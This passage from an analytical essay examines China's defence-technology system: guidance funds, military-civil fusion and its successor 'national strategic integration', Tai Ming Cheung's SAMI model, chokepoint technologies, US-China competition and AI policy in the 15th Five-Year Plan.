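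The other method is the government guidance fund. A central or local authority puts in seed money, private investors are supposed to add more, and the fund buys stakes in young companies. By late 2018 China had over 2,000 of these funds, with a combined target of RMB 12.3 trillion (about $1.9 trillion). Cheung and Hagt estimate that perhaps 28 percent of this was for industries with both civilian and military uses, but they could not tell how much reached defence work.

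Funds set up specifically for fusion were much smaller, totaling just over RMB 260 billion ($40 billion), about what the PLA spent on procurement in 2018. Local governments had created roughly three-quarters of these funds. The national funds included a $4.8 billion Central Military-Civil Fusion Fund, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Military-Civil Fusion*.

The funds could do less than their headline totals suggest. Many missed their fundraising targets, and some that failed to attract private money never invested. Local funds had to invest locally, so some places paid for the same kind of factory as their neighbours while others had no suitable projects. Officials often managed the money because there weren't enough experienced investors, and they tended to favour established firms over the start-ups the funds were meant for. Share sales brought in capital, but Cheung and Hagt found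 that the arms groups' monopolies had, if anything, grown stronger. Minority shareholders in a state arms company have little power to change how it works.

### How large the system is

Cheung's estimate of less than 10 percent of GDP is best read as a ceiling, because it includes industries such as aviation and shipbuilding that also have many civilian customers. The China Project cites a lower figure from his book, 3.5 percent, which presumably reflects a narrower count.

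As a rough check, the arms groups' annual revenue of $367 billion was equal to between 2 and 3 percent of China's GDP in the late 2010s. That overstates their share of the economy, because revenue includes the cost of parts bought from suppliers. The core of the system is therefore probably a few percent of the economy, and any estimate close to 10 percent depends on how much civilian industry is included.

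Research spending is a different measure, since it covers every field from weapons to medicine. Cheung reports that China spent 2.6 percent of GDP on research and development in 2023, just under the 2.7 percent average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States spent 3.45 percent and Japan 3.44. Heavy research spending is not a reliable sign of a techno-security state, as Japan's figure shows.

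### From fusion to national strategic integration

Chinese officials at first promoted fusion loudly, publishing policy documents, holding trade fairs and encouraging scholars to study it. American officials read the same material and concluded that any Chinese company or university might be helping the PLA. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, described fusion as a key driver of the growing economic and technological competition between the two countries. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, went to Silicon Valley to warn companies about fusion.

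By then the Chinese term was already falling out of use. Cheung (2023) writes in *National Strategic Integration* that the authorities censored its use in 2019 because openness had harmed them. The work continued, and Xi was moving towards a phrase that foreigners had barely noticed, the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Cheung shortens this to national strategic integration (NSI) and traces it to a 2017 meeting of the fusion commission. *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, identifies an earlier use in a speech to a PLA unit in August 2016.

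Cheung counted how often the phrase appeared in four major Chinese news outlets and on the defence ministry's website. It averaged fewer than 20 mentions a year from 2017 to 2021, then jumped to 127 in the first nine months of 2023. The jump followed a speech to military delegates that March, in which Xi discussed the idea publicly in some detail for the first time. He gave it six priorities:

- joint work on strategic research projects, to make China self-reliant in advanced technology
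- faster progress in emerging technologies
- a tougher defence industry with more secure supply chains
- larger strategic reserves and better strategic infrastructure
- closer coordination of economic development with security
- support for the PLA's goals for 2027 and beyond

The reserves and supply chains go beyond what fusion usually covered, and a government that expected a long war or a blockade would want them. Cheung concludes that preparing for war is a central purpose of NSI. He cites a PLA general who wrote that the fighting in Ukraine had combined military with financial, technological and cyber warfare. The inference is reasonable, but Xi was speaking to military delegates and might have emphasized other things to a different audience.

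Cheung calls NSI the "bigger, bolder, and broader" successor to fusion, but the two are not fully separate. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration*, Xi told military delegates in 2018 that carrying out fusion was a prerequisite for building the integrated system. The fusion commission has kept its name and is in charge of NSI, probably together with the science commission. The leadership seems most likely to have replaced the label for foreign audiences and widened its ambition at the same time.

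The policy was still in place in March 2026, when Premier Li Qiang listed consolidating and enhancing the integrated system among the government's tasks for the year. IDSA reports that it will continue under the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. But when Cheung wrote in 2023, the government had issued no major policy document on NSI, and he expected few if any to follow. Outsiders have had to rely on short passages in speeches and on articles by Chinese military scholars, who define it very broadly. One list of the security fields it covers includes nuclear weapons, outer space, culture and food. Because the definition is so broad and there is no published budget or targets, it is hard to separate what NSI has changed from what ministries were already doing.

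## How the system develops technology, and how well it works

In his 2022 book, Cheung calls China's way of developing strategic technology Selective Authoritarian Mobilization and Innovation (SAMI). He based the model on Two Bombs, One Satellite, the crash programme that gave China, then a poor country, nuclear weapons in under ten years.

### SAMI letter by letter

"Selective" means that the leadership backs only a handful of projects. Mao's China lacked the resources for more. "Authoritarian" describes both the political system and how officials manage the projects. Cheung said in his podcast interview that the Politburo Standing Committee, and even Xi himself, head some of them. "Mobilization" means that the state then draws the best people and institutes from across the country into the chosen projects. This makes up for a thin research base and overrides ministries that would otherwise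 act independently. "Innovation" can mean inventing something or working from a foreign model, and early SAMI included both.

Cheung thinks organisation has mattered more than invention. In *China's Effective Model of Technological Advancement*, a chapter of his book, he credits China's successes in large technological projects mainly to sustained attention from top leaders and whole-of-nation support (Cheung, 2022). But he is explaining successes, and to know whether leaders' attention produces them, one would also need to look at projects that had it and still struggled.

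Xi's government made jet engines one of its new megaprojects in the mid-2010s, but according to a Chinese forecast from 2023, China's engines will still trail the world's leaders in 2030. Attention from top officials can bring engineers together quickly, but it probably can't replace decades of experience with alloys and precision machining.

The method isn't unique to China. Bitzinger calls the Manhattan Project a classic example of SAMI. Cheung (2017), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of China's Defense Industry and Acquisition System*, cites an American study that found that top-level support was also the most important factor in fast US weapons programmes. Democracies can evidently use the method when they are frightened enough, whereas China has made this emergency method routine.

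### From the leaders' decision to a missile

The anti-ship ballistic missile shows how a project moves through the system. China's leaders included it in the 995 programme, their response to the 1999 embassy bombing, as a way to threaten American aircraft carriers.

The engineers did not start from nothing. Cheung classes the missile as a "rapid acquisition", meaning that it met an urgent need with mature technology, in this case the existing DF-21 family of missiles. (His 2017 paper calls it the DF-21C, but the anti-ship version is the DF-21D.)

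According to Cheung, developers of favoured weapons overlap or skip development stages, so production can begin while testing continues. Senior leaders review progress and remove obstacles, but they also interfere and ask for more reports. The factory then builds a very small batch, sometimes only one or two weapons, which the armed forces put into service. It goes on to build improved versions in small numbers until the armed forces are satisfied and place a large order. Early research can be very quick. For the J-15 carrier fighter it took two or three years, though engineering and testing took much longer.

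In December 2010, about eleven years after the bombing, the American commander in the Pacific said that the DF-21D anti-ship missile had reached initial operational capability. China paraded it in 2015 with the newer DF-26, and displayed several hypersonic anti-ship missiles in 2025. The DF-21D adapted an existing design to a new use, so it is hard to label as either original or imitative.

### Absorbing foreign technology

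The other route is IDAR, short for introduce, digest, assimilate and re-innovate. China used it to copy the Russian Su-27 fighter. It assembled the aircraft under licence, and its engineers took it apart to learn how the design worked. They then replaced Russian systems with local ones and produced their own version, the J-11B. Projects with the leadership's backing could also depend on foreign technology. The J-15, for example, came from a prototype of another Russian fighter, the Su-33.

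Cheung regards absorption as a low-risk way to catch up, because someone else has already found what works. A country can spend more on engineering and less on research, and it saves years. Absorption can also lead to independence. Chinese shipyards relied on Russian technology until the mid-2000s, but by the 2010s they were building warships to wholly Chinese designs, though with some imported parts.

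But absorption can't take China past the countries it learns from, and it depends on their willingness to sell. Cheung (2019), in *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, reports Xi's view that IDAR no longer works as well as it did under Hu, because foreign countries often refuse to sell core technologies at any price. In the podcast, Cheung said the Chinese view is that they know how to copy and re-engineer, but that this "will never get us to the front". He also warned in 2017 that original work would cost more and take longer. China's record of fast, cheap weapons development is therefore a poor guide to how it will do at the frontier.

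### The 2025 revision

In his November 2025 report, Cheung changed the model's S to stand for "strong" and replaced "innovation" with "original innovation". He calls the revised model SAMI 2.0 and dates it from 2012, when Xi took power.

"Strong" refers to Xi's aim of turning a big country into a powerful one, with advanced factories and technology it doesn't have to import. The change from "selective" to "strong" fits the facts, because China now pursues far more projects than Mao could. But it weakens the model by replacing a method, which helped explain why the early projects succeeded, with a goal that nearly every government has.

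Despite the new emphasis on original work, Cheung describes a system in which a high-end part tries to invent while a much larger part still absorbs technology from others. He expects the inventive part to need another one to two decades, because China has to build up research universities, national laboratories and scientists of Nobel Prize quality. Xi also wants quicker returns, and since 2023 he has promoted "new quality productive forces", a slogan for high-technology industries such as electric vehicles and humanoid robots.

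Cheung says that SAMI 2.0 now rests on three premises: the world is deglobalising, a regional war has become more likely, and China's access to Western science and technology is ending permanently. Losing that access would hurt the absorptive part most, years before the inventive part is ready to replace it.

### The new whole-of-nation system

Xi's main tool for mobilisation is the "new whole-of-nation system", which the party endorsed in 2019 and spelled out in September 2022. The old system typically gave a project to one institute in one industry and paid for it from the state budget. Under the new system, officials are supposed to choose teams competitively from many industries and bring in market funding as well. Cheung gives an example from a Chinese magazine, in which the managers of Chang'e 4, the probe that landed on the far side of the Moon in 2019, accepted research bids from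 institutions outside the space industry.

The teams are often innovation consortia. By 2024 China had set up two dozen at the central level, in fields such as industrial software, carbon fibre and networks for sharing computing power. A large state-owned company leads each one, with universities, research institutes and private firms as members. Central agencies organize most of these consortia and appoint their leaders. Provinces and companies have also formed thousands of looser consortia, mainly for commercial reasons.

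Cheung lists the central consortia's fields and members but gives no results, so it's too early to call them a success. The state still chooses who leads them, which is hard to reconcile with the official promise to let the market play a decisive role.

The new five-year plan suggests that China's leaders are somewhat aware of this. It promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches and partners and to decide how to divide the money, according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Ben Murphy of Georgetown University reads the promise as an admission of failure. Many of China's discoveries come from state universities and institutes that have little contact with the companies that could use them. The previous plan also called for companies to lead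 innovation, and Murphy thinks the gap has widened since.

### What the results show

Some of the most quoted evidence concerns "chokepoints", technologies that China needs and other countries control. In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper close to the science ministry, ran a series of articles on 35 of them, including chipmaking machines, heavy gas turbines and aviation design software. Chinese media organisations reviewed the list in 2023 and counted only 14 that were still chokepoints.

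The apparent 60 percent reduction in dependence over five years comes from a count by journalists. The count gives a type of steel the same weight as the machines that print advanced chips. It also starts from a list fixed in 2018, so it misses any dependence that appeared later, and Chinese media had a strong incentive to report good news. The total doesn't distinguish laboratory prototypes from products that factories can buy in quantity.

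In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Engineering compared 26 Chinese industries with the world's leaders and found China behind in 15. The gap was "large" in ten, including civilian aircraft, robots and biomedicine, and wider still in five: integrated circuits; operating systems and industrial software; the core information equipment for smart factories; aircraft engines; and farm machinery. Cheung translates the label for these five as "significant", but the Chinese is closer to "enormous". A 2023 update predicted that many of the ten would join the world's advanced ranks by 2030 but that the other five would all still lag.

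The academy's findings are more useful than the newspaper's because they cover whole industries and include continuing failures. However, engineers who advise a government may exaggerate gaps to attract funding, and the 2023 update is a forecast. Even so, both exercises list chips, engines and software as problems, and these matter a great deal to a modern military.

China has also spent heavily on big science facilities, such as particle accelerators and large telescopes. It invested in 33 of these projects between 1960 and 2010, and Cheung puts the total in the mid-70s by the end of 2025. By Chinese estimates, the United States has about 60. But only a handful of the Chinese projects are world-class, and the vast majority lag well behind their foreign counterparts.

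Cheung bases his most optimistic assessment on the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, where China showed a new intercontinental missile, large underwater drones, a compact laser weapon and a family of hypersonic anti-ship missiles. He concludes that the arms industry is "decisively shifting" from advanced imitation to original innovation in every sector, and that its new weapons are ready, or nearly ready, for full-rate production.

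The parade supports part of that conclusion, because it shows that China can develop many kinds of weapon at once, which it could not do in the 1990s. But a parade can't show how reliable a missile is, how many exist or how much of the design is original, and organisers leave out the weapons that failed. Testing Cheung's claim about originality would require evidence from inside the programmes, most of which is secret.

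### Where the model is weak

Cheung told the podcast that the state often picks winners badly and that the system lacks competition and transparency. In his 2019 chapter, he describes these problems in the arms industry. One or two state corporations dominated each sector and usually received contracts without a rival bid. The armed forces paid them their costs plus 5 percent, so a company that cut its costs also reduced its profit. Contracts for complex weapons could be a page or two long and often didn't specify price, quality or deadlines. Communication was so poor that Hu apparently didn't know about the first publicised flight of the J-20 stealth fighter in January 2011, which took place while the American defence secretary was in China.

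Cheung thinks heavy funding, momentum and SAMI itself have made up for many of these faults. Leaders can force rival agencies to cooperate and rescue projects in trouble. In 2019 he wrote that much of the arms industry's recent progress probably wouldn't have happened without these leaders. Xi took part in more than 30 publicly reported military and defence-technology events in his first four years, considerably more than Jiang or Hu.

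This remedy works best when the list of projects is short. Bitzinger observes that under Xi "everything is a priority". The new five-year plan seems to support him. It calls for decisive breakthroughs in six areas of core technology and lists eight frontier fields, from nuclear fusion to polar exploration. China can afford more projects than it could under Mao, and the party's new science commission can supervise some of them. But if leaders' attention is the main cause of success, as Cheung argues, each new priority leaves less attention for the others.

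Cheung calls the open-ended concentration of power in Xi the gravest risk to the techno-security state. He also sees advantages in it, because officials will carry out Xi's innovation strategy vigorously for fear of the consequences, and Xi's long tenure gives the strategy time to work. Bitzinger is more pessimistic, inferring that Xi's tight control could severely slow innovation and discourage technical risk-taking, especially in AI, robotics, cloud computing and microelectronics. Fear is effective at making officials meet targets, but it discourages them from reporting that a target was wrong, which original research often requires.

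In Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind argues that China progressed because its leaders combined firm political control with selective economic openness and invested heavily in education. Cheung gives more credit to mobilisation. Both may be right, because nuclear weapons needed mobilisation, while consumer industries needed markets and foreign contacts. But if Lind is right about the wider economy, a system designed for the end of Western access is giving up some of the openness that helped China succeed.

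### Who is ahead

The American government leaves private companies to work out how to meet military needs, so competing firms can try several approaches and one bad official choice does less damage. Cheung said in 2022 that this system had worked very well and had clearly beaten the Soviet Union's state-led model. He thought the outcome of the contest with China was harder to predict because China had reduced some of the Soviet model's weaknesses.

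Cheung's assessment of China's current technological position has changed less than his view of its future. In July 2022 he put China half a generation to a generation behind the leading countries, apart from "pockets of excellence" such as supercomputers, quantum technology and space. In a March 2023 talk he concluded that the United States still had an overall strategic advantage, partly because top-down government limits innovation in China's private sector. In November 2025 he wrote that China still had "a long way to go", though it was beginning to catch up in nuclear fusion, quantum computing and communications, hypersonics and high-performance computing.

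By then the Trump administration had begun cutting federal research money and disrupting leading universities. Cheung warned that China might catch up sooner as a result, so his forecast depends as much on American research funding as on SAMI.

Other writers also see an American lead at the frontier. Lind counts semiconductors, aerospace, advanced defence, biotechnology and AI among America's strengths, according to China Books Review (2026), and thinks China may never overtake the United States. She adds that China can be a dangerous rival without doing so. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, finds Chinese companies better at applied technologies, which they can bring to market quickly, but says China's challenge at the frontier is already under way.

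### AI as a test case

AI is hard to fit into a state-led model because private companies build many of China's leading AI systems. Cheung has written little about those companies. In 2022 he said China was advancing in AI, though more in its ability to use information than in the technology itself. His 2025 report treats AI as one of several strategic technologies that the civilian and military systems should develop together.

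The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, gives AI far more prominence than the previous plan did. In the DigiChina forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six. The plan calls for high-performance AI chips, better basic software, research on new kinds of model and on how models reach their decisions, a national computing network, and the use of AI throughout industry, science and public services. A separate government programme from 2025 set targets of 70 percent penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats those figures as signals to officials and companies about where to focus.

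China's 15th Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" for computer chips and other core technologies without saying what they are. *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, finds a clue to what they might be in a Communist Party journal, which pointed to the subsidies and local-production rules in American and European chip laws. Trivium doubts that the state can do much to speed up chip development. On artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities), the plan says only that China will explore possible paths.

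Chips fit SAMI well because the leadership has set the goal of doing without foreign suppliers and is steering money and institutions towards it. AI models fit less well. Charles Sun of Yale, also writing in the DigiChina forum, argues that the state is making the choices it prefers cheaper rather than telling companies which models to build or which chips to use. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips.

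Companies have responded in their own interest. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public-sector customers had come to expect it. DeepSeek gives its models away. Sun sees this as a sensible commercial bet for a company short of computing power, and one that also happens to suit the government.

Sun doesn't discuss Cheung's model, but this arrangement looks more like the American practice of rewarding companies for their cooperation than like the building of the bomb. The Chinese state can still use harsher measures, as the 2021 crackdown on technology companies showed. Through subsidies, it can also favour particular technologies without giving an order. If the favoured chips turn out to be a poor choice, companies that have built their models around them will suffer too.
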